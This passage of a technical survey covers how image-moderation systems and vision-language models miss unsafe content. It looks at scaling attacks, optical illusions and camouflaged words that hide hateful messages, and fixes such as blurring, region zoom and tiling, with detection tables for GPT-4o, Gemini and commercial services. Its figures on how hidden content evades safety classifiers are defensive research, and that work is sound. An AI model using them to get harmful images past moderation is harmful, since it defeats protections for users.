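PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean of the squared differences between corresponding pixels, so a low PSNR means that the two versions differ a lot.

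When the manipulation affected only a small area, both methods fell to about 50%, the same as guessing. MSE is an average over the whole picture, so it dilutes small changes, as embeddings do. If the altered area covers 2% of the picture, it contributes a fiftieth of what it would if the whole picture had changed, which adds 17 decibels to the PSNR. The ordinary loss of detail in the rest of the picture then hides the difference.

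Dividing the picture into pieces and comparing each piece raised the accuracy to about 76%. The most accurate single method, at 90%, looks for regular traces that the manipulation leaves in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes how quickly its brightness varies. But this method failed against someone who knew about it, while pixel comparisons were more reliable, so Quiring and colleagues recommend using both. Together, the two detected 86% of the small manipulations with a false positive rate of 2%.

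The normal pictures in this test were photographs. Generated posters, fabrics and pages of small print may differ more between two resizers, so a developer would have to set the threshold again using pictures like those the generator makes.

Reading the picture at a second size can also help. Students at University College London explain in *Exploring an Attack on Image Scaling Algorithms* (Bentham's Gaze, 2021) that a manipulation depends on one combination of original and final size. Resizing the picture to a different size could stop the manipulation from working and even reveal the original content.

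### Hateful illusions

In some pictures, fine detail hides larger content. A well-known generated picture from 2023 shows people on a busy street at night. From a distance, their clothes form the word "OBEY". Up close, only coats and faces are visible, because the letters are made of light and dark areas spread across the frame. Blurring the picture removes the coats and faces but leaves the letters. Crops are unlikely to reveal such a word because it may fill the whole frame.

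*Hate in Plain Sight* (Qu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether moderation tools detect hateful content of this kind. The researchers generated 1,860 pictures, each combining one of 30 ordinary scenes with one of 62 hateful messages (23 slurs or phrases and 39 symbols). Three people looked for the message in each picture. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 pictures, and found it in another 540 only after blurring or shrinking the picture. The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine vision-language models on these 1,571 pictures. For some of these tools, the table shows the share of pictures flagged and the share flagged when the same messages appeared openly.

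| Checker | Open words | Open symbols | Hidden words | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q16 | 69.6% | 84.6% | 20.9% | 24.5% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 65.2% | 23.1% | 3.3% | 3.6% |
| Microsoft's multimodal moderation | 21.7% | 43.6% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's moderation model | 4.3% | 2.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 89.7% | 3.0% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

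OpenAI's moderation model missed almost all the open messages too, so its low detection rates on the hidden ones are weak evidence about the effect of illusions. The results for GPT-4o and Gemini 2 are more informative, because these models recognised most or all of the open messages. GPT-4o's perfect score on the open messages is partly due to the test's design, since Qu and colleagues had used GPT-4o to remove messages it didn't classify as hateful. But that filtering doesn't explain why it missed about 97% of the hidden ones. Even in pictures where people noticed the message immediately, it flagged only about 5% of the words and 4% of the symbols.

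Step-by-step instructions for finding hidden patterns lowered GPT-4o's rates to 0.4%. LLaVA-Next did best of the vision-language models given these instructions, at about 10%. Qu and colleagues also asked the models what was hidden in 260 similar pictures in which the hidden content was only digits, and the best model, Gemini 2, was right 9.5% of the time. The models therefore usually failed to recognise the shapes, whether or not they were hateful.

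The embeddings show the same problem. When Qu and colleagues passed the pictures through CLIP, the embeddings clustered by scene, whatever the hidden message was, and were closer to the description of the scene than to the message. Q16 takes CLIP embeddings as input, so some of its correct verdicts may be due to gloomy scenes rather than the messages. Qu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data contained few such illusions.

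### Hidden words in posts

A post can also hide a word that is harmless alone but harmful when read with the text around it. *When Harmful Content Gets Camouflaged* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces CamHarmTI, a benchmark of more than 4,500 such posts. Each post combines a sentence that lacks one word with a picture that contains the word. Objects such as seashells spell the word in some pictures, while in others the arrangement of the whole scene or slight changes in brightness form it.

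114 people judged six posts each without knowing about the hidden words. They recognised between 64% and 89% of the posts as harmful, depending on the type of picture and the device. They did better on phones than on computers for all three types, possibly because a smaller screen makes the words easier to see, but only 17 people used a computer. Four other people, who knew there were words to find, read almost all of them. The table compares them with some of the 12 models that Li and colleagues tested.

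| | Plain text | Word formed by objects | Word formed by the scene | Word formed by brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People told to look | | 97.0% | 95.8% | 98.3% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 90.6% | 0.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 84.4% | 0.3% | 3.8% |
| Grok 4 | 97.7% | 88.7% | 1.0% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 70.4% | 0.5% | 4.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 76.3% | 54.1% | 2.1% | 4.6% |

The models can read unusual lettering, such as a word made of seashells, but fail when the letters are visible only in the picture as a whole. A larger language model doesn't help much. Qwen2.5-VL-72B read 0.6% of the words formed by scenes, compared with 0.5% for the version with about a tenth of the parameters. Li and colleagues suspect the problem lies in the vision encoder, which is similar in both.

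Some models labelled posts harmful without recognising the hidden word. LLaVA-1.5-13B recognised 0.4% of the words formed by scenes but labelled 38.9% of those posts harmful. Since all these posts contain harmful messages, a model that labels everything harmful gets a good score. The share of words a model recognises is therefore a better measure of whether it has found the hidden content.

### Shrinking and blurring as a remedy

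Shrinking a picture can help software find a hidden word, much as stepping back can help a person. Li, Cai and Wang (2025) tested this in *SemVink* with 112 pictures, half with hidden words and half with hidden objects. When asked directly about the full-size pictures, each of 11 vision-language models recognised at most 1.8% of the words and 5.4% of the objects. Even when the question named the hidden content, no model exceeded 11%. After the researchers shrank the pictures to between 32 and 128 pixels, every model recognised at least 91% of both.

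Shrinking a picture to 224 pixels, the usual input size for a checker, is apparently not enough to reveal content that appears only at small scale. LLaVA-1.5, which takes input at 336 pixels, recognised none of the words or objects in the full-size pictures. It recognised 91% of the words and 98% of the objects once the pictures were shrunk further.

Li and colleagues attribute the effect to repetition in the encoder's output. The encoder produced about 1,000 nearly identical lists of numbers for different patches of large pictures, and about 10 for small ones. But large pictures also have many more patches, so this difference doesn't prove that repetition causes the failure. A simpler explanation is that shrinking a picture removes distracting detail.

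The right size for the smaller copy depends on the picture and the model. If the copy is too small, the thin strokes of Chinese characters merge. In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) repeated the test with a smaller model, Qwen2-VL-2B, and shrank the longer edge to 64 pixels. The model recognised only 2.7% of the hidden content, compared with 17.0% at full size. They conclude that the tiny pictures gave the model's encoder too little information. Blurring the picture, or enlarging the small copy again, would remove the detail without reducing the number of patches.

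Qu and colleagues blurred their hateful illusions and then spread the brightness values over the full range from black to white, which strengthens faint differences. GPT-4o's true positive rate rose from 3% to 70%, and Q16's from 21% to 82%. On CamHarmTI, Li and colleagues also found that shrinking the images helped with words formed by scenes and by brightness.

These tests show that the content becomes recognisable, but not how often a model would find something in the blurred copy of a harmless picture. *SemVink* used only pictures with hidden content, and the gains for GPT-4o and Q16 come from hateful pictures alone. Chen and Soydaner included harmless illusions with hidden digits and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of hateful and harmless pictures judged correctly. Without further training, no single filter they tested, including blurring, scored much above 60%,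 compared with 50% for guessing. Some of these filters revealed more hateful messages but also caused more false alarms.

### Training with hidden content

Training reduces both kinds of error. Qu and colleagues trained CLIP-based classifiers on about 3,000 illusions, half hateful and half harmless. The best one, which works like Q16, classified 93.8% of the test pictures correctly when training also changed the encoder, but only 63.7% when the encoder was left unchanged. This suggests that an unchanged CLIP embedding of the original picture doesn't contain enough usable information about the hidden message. The same messages probably appeared in the training and test pictures, so the result may not apply to new messages. Qu and colleagues also warn that the dataset may be too small for training.

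Li and colleagues trained only the vision encoders of two models, using 500 pictures of each type. This raised the share of words that Qwen2.5-VL-7B could read from 0.5% to 89.3% for words formed by scenes, and from 4.9% to 76.4% for words formed by brightness. Its results on a general test hardly changed. Training only the first layers of the encoder worked almost as well as training all of them.

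Chen and Soydaner left the encoder unchanged and gave it more versions of each picture. Their system makes seven: the original, one with stronger contrast, one that shows outlines, three that separate the foreground from the background, and one with heavy blurring. It compares each version with the same version of every known hateful message. The score for message j is proportional to

α₁ cos(**x**₁, **m**₁ⱼ) + α₂ cos(**x**₂, **m**₂ⱼ) + … + α₇ cos(**x**₇, **m**₇ⱼ)

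where **x**ₖ and **m**ₖⱼ are the embeddings of version k of the picture and of the message, after a small trained network has adjusted them. Another small network chooses the weights αₖ for each picture. The fainter the message, the more weight it gives to the blurred version. A further network decides whether the picture is hateful.

The system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2%, compared with 79.5% for a trained system that used only the original picture. Weighting all seven versions of the picture equally gave 89.1%, so most of the improvement came from using more versions rather than from choosing among them. The system caught 95.9% of the hateful illusions and wrongly flagged 9.4% of the harmless ones. It needs a library of known messages, and it did worse on types of symbols absent from its training.

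### The case for a low-resolution view

A checker with a higher input resolution would recognise small objects and fine print more reliably, but these results suggest it could still miss words and symbols formed by the picture as a whole. Dividing the picture into tiles can make them even harder to detect. If a three-letter word fills the width of a 1024-pixel picture, each letter is about 340 pixels wide, which is too wide to fit in a 224-pixel tile.

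Multi-scale reading should therefore include both enlarged parts of the picture and a copy with less detail than the checker's normal input. The copy adds little computation, since a 64-pixel version has about 21 patches, compared with 256 for the normal input. If the encoder handles such small pictures badly, the software can enlarge the copy back to 224 pixels, which takes as much computation as one more crop.

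False alarms are a bigger problem. If one picture in 10,000 has hidden prohibited content, and checking blurred copies wrongly flags 1% of the others, the check adds about 100 wrong blocks for every picture that has such content. The blurred copy therefore needs its own threshold, which developers should set using blurred versions of both ordinary pictures and harmless illusions. Alternatively, a positive result on the blurred copy could trigger a closer check rather than a block. A vision-language model could identify the word or symbol in the blurred copy, and the system would block the picture only if a second step confirmed that it was there and violated the policy.

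## Moderation systems that find regions and enlarge them

Fixed crops and blurred copies treat every picture alike, regardless of where its content lies. A moderation system can also look for areas that deserve attention and inspect them more closely. These region proposals can be much tighter than fixed crops. If the system draws a 128-pixel box around a 64-pixel object and enlarges the box to 224 pixels, the object becomes 112 pixels wide, compared with 28 in Jin and colleagues' smallest crop of a 1024 × 1024 picture.

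### Naming, boxing and enlarging

*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes VModA, a moderation system for social networks that combines existing models without further training. A super-resolution model first enlarges the picture to 2,048 pixels on its longer side, adding plausible detail. A tagging model, RAM, then lists the objects, people and scenery it recognises, and a detector, Grounding DINO, draws boxes around the listed items. Finally, a vision-language model checks any text, the whole picture and each boxed region against a written rule.

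When the vision-language model received only a cropped region, it often guessed at what lay outside the crop. A hand with a red stain, for example, could come from a picture of an injury, a kitchen or a painter's studio. A model that has to give a verdict from the crop alone may make up the rest of the scene and base its verdict on that.

VModA therefore makes a new picture with the whole original on the left and the enlarged region on the right. A red box and a coloured overlay mark the region in the original, and lines connect it to the enlarged version. VModA instructs the model to judge the enlarged part, but the model can check the left side to see whose hand it is.

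The left side provides the context, so VModA can use a tighter box than Jin and colleagues, whose crops had to include some of the surroundings. But the two views share the model's input, so each gets only some of the pixels.

Showing a model both the whole picture and a crop doesn't always prevent mistakes. *LookWise* (2026), which studies ordinary questions about pictures, gives an example of a model asked what a street sign prohibited. From the whole picture alone, it correctly answered "speeding". With an added crop that highlighted the words "SLOW DOWN!", it answered "slow down". The crop was legible, but it drew the model's attention to the wrong words.

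### Results against commercial services

Bao and colleagues tested VModA with four vision-language models. The pornography test had 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral pictures. The other two tests in the table had only pictures that break the rule, with 300 video frames of school bullying in one and 1,305 pictures with blood in the other. The numbers of misses are calculated from the published rates.

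| Checker | Pornography: accuracy | Pornographic pictures missed | School bullying flagged | Blood flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sightengine | 91.9% | 27 | 40.7% | 83.4% |
| Amazon Rekognition | 94.4% | 14 | 26.7% | 76.0% |
| Microsoft Azure | 95.2% | 31 | 6.0% | 64.1% |
| VModA with MiniCPM-V | 96.2% | 3 | 78.0% | 96.7% |
| VModA with DeepSeek-VL | 90.9% | 30 | 73.3% | 92.6% |
| VModA with LLaVA | 90.2% | 123 | 87.0% | 95.2% |
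| VModA with GPT-4o | 98.5% | 33 | 95.0% | 88.4% |

With MiniCPM-V, VModA's accuracy on pornography is one percentage point higher than Azure's. This difference of 20 pictures out of 2,000 could be due to chance. The difference in misses is more convincing, because VModA missed 3 pornographic pictures and Azure missed 31, while each raised about 70 false alarms. The figures for GPT-4o can't all be right, because they include 33 misses and an accuracy of 98.5%, which allows only 30 errors in total.

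VModA has a much larger lead on school bullying, but it had a rule that expressly prohibited aggression among students, while the services used fixed categories. Bao and colleagues also ran VModA on the same frames with their general rule against violence. Its true positive rate fell from 78.0% to 36.3% with MiniCPM-V, below Sightengine's rate, and from 95.0% to 67.8% with GPT-4o. VModA could enlarge regions in both runs, so a large part of its lead came from the wording of the rule. The frames also come from only 15 videos, and frames from the same video tend to look alike.

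The bullying and blood tests include no safe pictures, so they can't measure false alarms. A test on photographs of protests, each with a violence score from 0 to 1, gives some indication of them. VModA with MiniCPM-V flagged 87% of the photographs with scores between 0.6 and 0.7, compared with 30% to 54% for the three services. But it also flagged 13% of the photographs with a score of 0, while the services flagged at most 4%. Bao and colleagues found that some of these contained aggressive text or racist symbols, which the violence scores don't measure, so not all of them are false alarms.

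### The missing test of the zoom step

Bao and colleagues chart which step of VModA first caught each unsafe picture, but they did not run VModA with only the zoom step switched off. The chart shows that the zoom step caught pictures that the model had passed when it judged them whole, though a later step might have caught them anyway. The zoom step also gives the model several more attempts at each picture, so asking about the whole picture again might have caught some of the same pictures.

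In two examples, the zoom step found small content that the comparison methods missed. One is a picture of a frightening character with a little blood on its head, and the other is a surveillance image with a fight at the edge. Bao and colleagues left out the zoom step for memes to save time, so VModA's meme results provide no evidence about it.

The comparison with plain vision-language models is also hard to interpret. On its own, MiniCPM-V classified 49.0% of the pornography test correctly, but 77% of its errors were refusals to answer. VModA gets around refusals by asking each question ten times, with settings that make the answers vary. A separate language model then discards the refusals and combines the other answers into one verdict. Much of MiniCPM-V's improvement from 49.0% to 96.2% may therefore come from handling refusals rather than from enlarging regions.

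LLaVA is a better test because it almost never refused. Its accuracy rose only from 89.6% to 90.2%. Its false alarms fell from about 185 to 73, but the number of pornographic pictures it missed rose from 21 to 123. VModA uses the any-positive rule, under which extra views can only add flags. The new instructions or the way VModA combines answers must therefore have made LLaVA less likely to flag a picture, and this outweighed any benefit from the zoom.

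To isolate that benefit, a tester could run the system in three ways: with the whole picture only, with extra readings of the whole picture, and with the same number of readings of enlarged regions. The difference between the last two results is the effect of enlarging.

### The cost of enlarging one region at a time

For a picture with eight regions, VModA samples 80 answers about the regions and 10 about the whole picture from the vision-language model. The language model also combines nine sets of answers. If none of these steps finds a violation, VModA describes the objects in the picture, then what they are doing, then any possible symbolism, and judges the picture again after each description. Ten samples for each description and verdict add 60 answers, for a total of 150.

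VModA stops checking a picture at the first violation, so safe pictures take the most computation. For a generator whose pictures are nearly all safe, stopping early saves almost none of it. If one picture in a thousand is unsafe, even skipping all the work on unsafe pictures would reduce total computation by only about 0.1%.

Bao and colleagues don't report running times. Ninety answers can take less than ninety times the computation of one, because a server can process each view once and reuse the result for all ten answers about it. The server still has to process nine views and write ninety answers.

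A developer could also enlarge a region only when its detail wouldn't survive the shrinking, as *Know When to Zoom* (2026) recommends. The paper reports that newer Claude models reduce a large picture to at most 2,576 pixels on its longer side. A 64-pixel object in a 4096 × 4096 picture would still be 40 pixels wide, compared with 3.5 in a 224-pixel copy. Enlarging restores less detail for such a model, though it can still reduce the influence of the surroundings.

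### Hiding parts of the picture

A second system from 2025 finds regions but doesn't enlarge them. *Malicious Image Analysis via Vision-Language Segmentation Fusion* (Hang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system meant to show human moderators which objects make a picture harmful. It uses the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines the things in a picture without naming them. The system merges outlines that largely overlap and keeps the highest-ranked ones. For each remaining region, it makes one version of the picture with the region blacked out and one with everything else blacked out.

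A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then judges every version against a written policy. It has to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and the system reads the model's internal scores for the two answers, l₁ and l₀, before it picks one. The harm score is

s = e^(l₁) / (e^(l₁) + e^(l₀))

which lies between 0 and 1. A single reading therefore gives a graded result, without ten written answers and a second model to combine them. The method only works if the developer has access to the internal scores.

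Suppose a picture of a robbery has a harm score of 0.95. Blacking out the gun lowers the score to 0.20, while blacking out everything except the gun lowers it only to 0.90. The system turns such scores into a map by adding them up for each pixel across the partly blacked-out versions. The formula in the paper adds each version's score to the hidden pixels, which would highlight the harmless background. To match the behaviour the paper describes, the formula must add the score to the visible pixels, so that the gun gets 0.90 and the background 0.20.

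Blacking out the surroundings can counteract dilution, but it doesn't give the remaining region more pixels. A knife that is too small for the model to recognise in the full picture stays the same size on a black background.

### The 790-picture test

Hang and colleagues collected 790 harmful pictures, some of them AI-generated, and outlined the objects that made each one harmful. They calculated their results from a random sample of 100 pictures. The system found 85.8% of the harmful objects (its recall), and 78.1% of the regions it marked were harmful (its precision). For comparison, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw boxes around harmful content directly. Its recall was 59.4% and its precision was 98.4%.

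According to the abstract, the system has 27.4% higher recall than the direct method "at comparable precision". The 27.4 is a difference in percentage points, calculated using a recall of 58.4% for the direct method, which appears in the text but not in the results table. With the table's figure, the difference is 26.4 points. About 22% of the regions the system marked were wrong, compared with less than 2% of the direct method's boxes, so the precision is not comparable.

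The two methods also had to meet different standards. The map counted as finding an object if it covered at least half of the object's area, even if it also covered a lot of background. A box counted only if the area it shared with the object's own box was more than half of the area the two boxes covered together. A box that contained the object's whole box but was twice as large would fail.

In one test, deliberate alterations to the pictures made SAM blend objects into the background, and the share of harmful objects it separated cleanly fell from 92.1% to 43.1%. But recall rose from 85.8% to 88.9%. Larger, less accurate regions can still cover the harmful objects, so the map can have high recall without isolating them.

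Hang and colleagues measured false alarms on harmless pictures. The system flagged one of 100 photographs from ImageNet, a collection of pictures of everyday objects and animals. The flagged photograph showed a pistol. With so few pictures, the 95% confidence interval for the false positive rate runs from almost 0% to about 5%. The photographs are also much easier to classify than the pictures of people in swimwear that Jin and colleagues used.

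The regions may have little to do with the low false positive rate. In its last step, the system rescales the map's values to run from 0 to 1, then multiplies them by the harm score of the whole picture. The map's highest value therefore equals that score. If a picture containing a small weapon scores only 0.1, no point on the map exceeds 0.1, even if the weapon scores 0.9 when everything else is hidden.

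The system can therefore explain a result the model would have given anyway, but it can't catch a picture whose harmful object was too small to affect the whole-picture score. To flag such pictures, a developer could use the highest score from any version instead, but this would be the any-positive rule again, and the 1% false positive rate would no longer apply.

Regions that are too small also cause problems. Without merging and ranking, the number of regions per picture rose from 1–5 to 30–50, recall fell by 19%, and precision fell by 20%. The model no longer classified a single eye or isolated body part as harmful. Hiding parts of a picture can also cause errors. In one sexual picture, the system marked two people's hair as the most harmful part, probably because blacking it out changed what the picture seemed to show.

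The system usually scores about ten versions of a picture, and each takes one to two seconds on one graphics processor. Scoring them one after another takes 10 to 20 seconds, or a few seconds if several run in parallel.

### Regions that the proposer misses

Both systems depend on earlier models to propose the right regions. If RAM doesn't name an object or Grounding DINO doesn't draw a box around it, VModA never enlarges it. If SAM doesn't outline an object, or the ranking drops it, Hang and colleagues' system never checks it separately from its surroundings.

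Suppose the checker catches a small unsafe region in the whole picture with probability w. The proposer finds the region with probability r, and the checker recognises it after enlargement with probability d. If these events are independent, the true positive rate is

1 − (1 − w)(1 − rd)

With w = 20%, d = 90% and r = 50%, this comes to 56%. A perfect checker for enlarged regions (d = 100%) would raise it only to 60%, but a proposer that found 90% of the regions (r = 90%) would raise it to 85%. A developer with a weak proposer therefore gains little from a better vision-language model.

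A proposer that works on a shrunken copy of the image can miss small objects for the same reason a checker can. RAM and Grounding DINO are also limited because content without a clear name or shape doesn't fit a list of objects. Hang and colleagues rejected a similar combination of named objects and segmentation as too restrictive for content such as irregular bloodstains and private body parts.

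SAM can outline objects without being given their names, but Hang and colleagues rank the outlined regions in a way that puts small ones at a disadvantage. They multiply SAM's confidence in each outline by the region's share of the picture and by a measure of how central it is. They prefer central regions because they expect harmful content near the middle, though their printed formula for centrality favours the edges. A person who fills 20% of a 1024 × 1024 picture gets about 50 times the area score of a 64 × 64-pixel object. If only five regions go through to the next step, the small object is unlikely to be among them.

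Neither paper reports how often the proposer finds regions of different sizes. The closest figure is Hang and colleagues' 92.1% for cleanly separated objects, but it combines all sizes. A tester could use their hand-drawn outlines to count how many small, medium and large objects lie inside at least one proposed region, without running the vision-language model. Fixed tiles don't leave any regions out because they cover the whole picture, but the model then also has to read tiles of empty sky.

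### Models that choose their own zoom

Some newer systems let the vision-language model decide where to look. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained RLAIF for Visual Safety*, gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B a tool that cuts out and enlarges any area the model specifies. They trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different responses and learns from the rewards they earn. The reward is

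R = 0.3 R(evidence) + 0.1 R(format) + 0.6 R(reasoning)

and each part is either 0 or 1. The evidence reward requires a crop that matches the name of a hazard, according to an encoder like CLIP. The format reward also requires a correctly written request for the tool. The reasoning reward requires an answer that names the hazard and explains the danger.

The model was tested on generated pictures with small or partly hidden hazards. Each picture came with an innocent-sounding question, such as whether it is safe to rinse glassware with the contents of a bottle. The table shows the share of answers that identified and explained the hazard.

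| | Chemicals | Home | Industry | Violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 57.1% | 25.0% | 17.9% | 30.0% |
| With the zoom tool, untrained | 60.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 37.5% |
| With the zoom tool, trained | 91.4% | 93.0% | 86.7% | 92.5% |

The zoom tool alone helped only a little, so the model apparently needs to learn when to use it and what to look for. The training also taught the model to explain hazards, and results fell most when Xu and colleagues removed the reasoning reward. They did not train a version without the tool, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from zooming.

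Directing a model's attention to hazards seems to help even without zooming. In the same comparison, OpenAI's o3 improved its result on violence from 30.0% to 75.0% when it first listed the hazards in a picture and then answered the question from that list. An output checker could do the same with two model calls and no enlarged regions.

The trained model's results don't transfer directly to output checkers. The violence percentages in the table match 12, 15 and 37 correct answers out of 40, so the sample is small. All the pictures contain hazards, so the scores don't measure false alarms on harmless ones. The questions also hint at where to zoom, for example by asking about a bottle, while an output checker has to search the picture without a hint.

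*When Safety Rationales Hallucinate* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested several existing zoom methods on detecting harmful memes, a task closer to moderation. On a set of memes about COVID-19, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 66.4% of the time without zooming. ZoomEye lowered its accuracy to 61.3%, while Visual CoT raised it to 70.3% and Thyme to 78.9%.

The improvement with Thyme probably doesn't come from seeing more detail. Wang and colleagues also checked whether the visual facts in each explanation were really in the picture. With Thyme, 71.4% were, slightly fewer than the 73.3% without zooming. The zoom methods rarely used their tools, and the crops were often too large to show the relevant detail. Wang and colleagues then trained a model, rewarding tool use only when it made the explanation more accurate than one written without the tool. This made the explanations more accurate but left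 the accuracy of the verdicts about the same.

A model that decides when to use tools can also reduce processing time for safe pictures. In *Tool-MCoT*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small moderation model that can call a text reader, a captioning model and an object detector. None of these enlarges a region, but deciding when to call one is similar to deciding when to zoom. The model called the detector for 26% of Twitter posts. It took 0.86 seconds per post with 63.4% accuracy, compared with 1.67 seconds and 65.5% when it always used all three tools.

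The loss could be larger than those two percentage points for small unsafe regions. Zhang and colleagues taught the model to skip the tools if it could classify a post correctly without them, and to call the detector if the picture had more than five detectable objects. An output checker doesn't know the correct answer in advance. If a small weapon is invisible in the shrunken copy of a simple landscape, the picture looks easy to classify, and nothing prompts the checker to zoom in.

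## Guard models that read a large picture in tiles

Tiling software covers the whole picture with fixed crops and gives the model all of them in detail, so the model can't miss a region by failing to zoom in on it. Many vision-language models process large pictures this way, and a guard model normally keeps the method of the model it was built from.

### From tiles to one verdict

Tiling usually works like this:

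1. The software resizes or pads the picture so that it divides evenly into squares of the encoder's input resolution, then cuts it into tiles.
2. The encoder processes each tile as if it were a complete picture.
3. The encoder also processes a small copy of the whole picture, which shows how the tiles fit together.
4. A small network turns the encoder's output into tokens, the units in which a language model takes in text. Each patch becomes one token, or several neighbouring patches share one.
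5. The language model receives the tokens of all the tiles and of the small copy, along with the written policy, and gives a single verdict.

*Llama Guard 3 Vision* (Chi, Karn and colleagues, 2024) describes a guard model from Meta that divides each picture into four tiles of 560 × 560 pixels. If the tiles form a square, they show the picture at 1120 × 1120. The 64-pixel object in a 2048 × 2048 picture is then 35 pixels wide, compared with 7 pixels in a 224-pixel copy. In a 4096 × 4096 picture, the same object is 17.5 pixels wide, only slightly more than one 14-pixel patch. With a fixed number of tiles, objects therefore still lose detail as pictures get larger.

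A detector that judges each crop separately, like Jin and colleagues', misses content that is harmful only when parts from different crops are combined. A language model that receives all the tiles at once can in principle recognise such a combination.

A joint verdict also keeps false alarms from adding up. If a checker judged 16 tiles and the small copy separately, and each judgment had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, it would wrongly block 16% of safe pictures. A joint reading produces one score, and the developer sets one threshold for it.

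Without the any-positive rule, however, dilution can return. The 64-pixel object in a 2048 × 2048 picture accounts for about 21 of more than 27,000 tokens. A language model can give those 21 tokens most of the weight, but only if it has been trained to.

### The token count for a 2048-pixel picture

The table compares two tile sizes for a 2048 × 2048 picture. The figures are based on 14-pixel patches, one token per patch, blank padding where the tiles extend beyond the picture, and a copy of the picture shrunk to the size of one tile.

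| | 336-pixel tiles | 560-pixel tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 49 (7 × 7) | 16 (4 × 4) |
| Patches per tile | 576 | 1,600 |
| Tokens, including the small copy | 28,800 | 27,200 |
| Pairs of patches in the encoder | 17 million | 44 million |
| Chance that a tile edge cuts a 64-pixel object | 32% | 18% |

The tile size hardly changes the number of tokens, because the tiles cover the same pixels in both cases. Most of the difference comes from padding. Six 336-pixel tiles span 2,016 pixels, so the seventh column contains only a 32-pixel strip of the picture, and the rest is padding. If the software first shrank the picture to 2,016 × 2,016 pixels, it would need 36 tiles and 21,312 tokens.

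Tiling mainly saves computation in the encoder. Without tiles, the encoder would compare about 460 million pairs of patches. Smaller tiles save more computation because the encoder compares patches only within the same tile, but they also cut through more objects.

The language model still has to process all the tokens together. Google's guard model, described in *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), was trained on inputs of at most about 8,000 tokens, so a picture with 27,200 tokens would be far too long. Merging every four patches into one token would cut the total to 6,800 but leave little room for the policy and the answer.

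Google's model checks one policy at a time, and its developers recommend storing the processed picture and reusing it for the next policy. Each picture takes up thousands of tokens, so this saves most of the computation when a provider has several policies.

### Objects on a tile edge

If a tile edge cuts through an object, the encoder processes each half separately. The language model receives both halves and may still recognise the object. It also receives the small copy, which shows the whole object, but only 17.5 pixels wide with 560-pixel tiles and 10.5 with 336-pixel tiles.

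Overlapping tiles solve this for small objects. If neighbouring tiles share a strip v pixels wide, any object up to v pixels wide and tall appears whole in at least one tile. For a picture W pixels wide and tiles T pixels wide, the number of tiles per row is

n = (W − v) / (T − v), rounded up

With 560-pixel tiles and a 64-pixel overlap, n, the number of tiles per side, is exactly 4. The overlap fills space that would otherwise be padding, so it adds no tiles or tokens. With 336-pixel tiles, the overlap raises n from 7 to 8. The picture needs 64 tiles and 37,440 tokens, 30% more tokens than without overlap.

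Tile edges can still cut objects wider than the overlap, but the pieces are larger, and the whole object is easier to recognise in the small copy. The small copy also shows words and shapes that span many tiles, but it may be too sharp to reveal content that appears only at very low resolution.

### Accuracy by object size

The benefit of extra pixels is easiest to measure with ordinary questions about pictures. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) used 4,370 questions from TextVQA, a benchmark in which a model must read text in a photograph. They marked the text that contained each answer and sorted the questions by how much of the picture that text covered. Text covering less than 0.5% counted as small (773 questions), from 0.5% to 5% as medium (2,411), and 5% or more as large (1,186). A 64 × 64-pixel object in a 1024 × 1024 picture covers 0.4%, so it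 would count as small. The regions that OpenAI pasted into its training pictures for DALL·E 3 covered 20%, four times the lower limit for large.

The researchers then cut out the smallest square that contained the answer, enlarged it to the model's input resolution, and repeated the test with both this crop and the original picture. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with the crop.

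| Model | Small | Small, with crop | Medium | Medium, with crop | Large | Large, with crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 12.1 | 55.8 | 19.6 | 52.0 | 36.3 | 45.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 21.8 | 69.6 | 30.6 | 61.6 | 45.3 | 53.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 39.4 | 70.0 | 47.7 | 65.4 | 50.7 | 57.0 |
| Qwen-VL | 56.4 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 75.5 | 68.6 | 71.1 |
| GPT-4o | 65.8 | 75.6 | 72.8 | 81.3 | 69.2 | 71.7 |

Every model did worse on small text than on medium or large text, and the crop helped every model most with small text. GPT-4o gained almost as much on medium text.

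Zhang and colleagues conclude that small size causes the errors. But the crop both enlarges the text and shows the model which text the question is about. All five models did better on small text with the crop than on large text without it, and a difference in size alone can't easily explain that.

They also measured which parts of the picture the models attended to. In most layers, the region with the answer received more attention than other regions of the same size, even when the model answered incorrectly. This suggests that the models often found the right place but couldn't read what was there. But above-average attention doesn't prove that a model had singled out the right word, especially if other text was nearby.

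One method in the paper uses the model's attention to choose the crop automatically. It divides the attention for the question by the attention for a general request to describe the picture, then crops the area with the highest values. This raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on TextVQA from 47.8% to 55.2% and took about one second on a graphics processor. Accuracy did not fall on three benchmarks with mostly large objects.

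The search itself needs high resolution, as the method's results show on V*, a benchmark of 191 pictures that average about 2250 × 1580 pixels. When LLaVA-1.5 searched the shrunken picture, the crop raised its accuracy from 42.4% to 47.6%. When it searched blocks of less than 1024 × 1024 pixels separately, accuracy reached 62.3%. The shrunken picture had probably lost some of the objects completely, so the model's attention couldn't be used to find them.

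Crops also helped LLaVA-NeXT, a newer model that supports higher resolutions. They raised its accuracy on V* from 58.1% to 61.8%, a difference of seven questions. High resolution and crops therefore seem to solve much of the same problem, and a model with one gains less from the other. Crops did little for questions about counting or how objects relate, because the method enlarges only one region.

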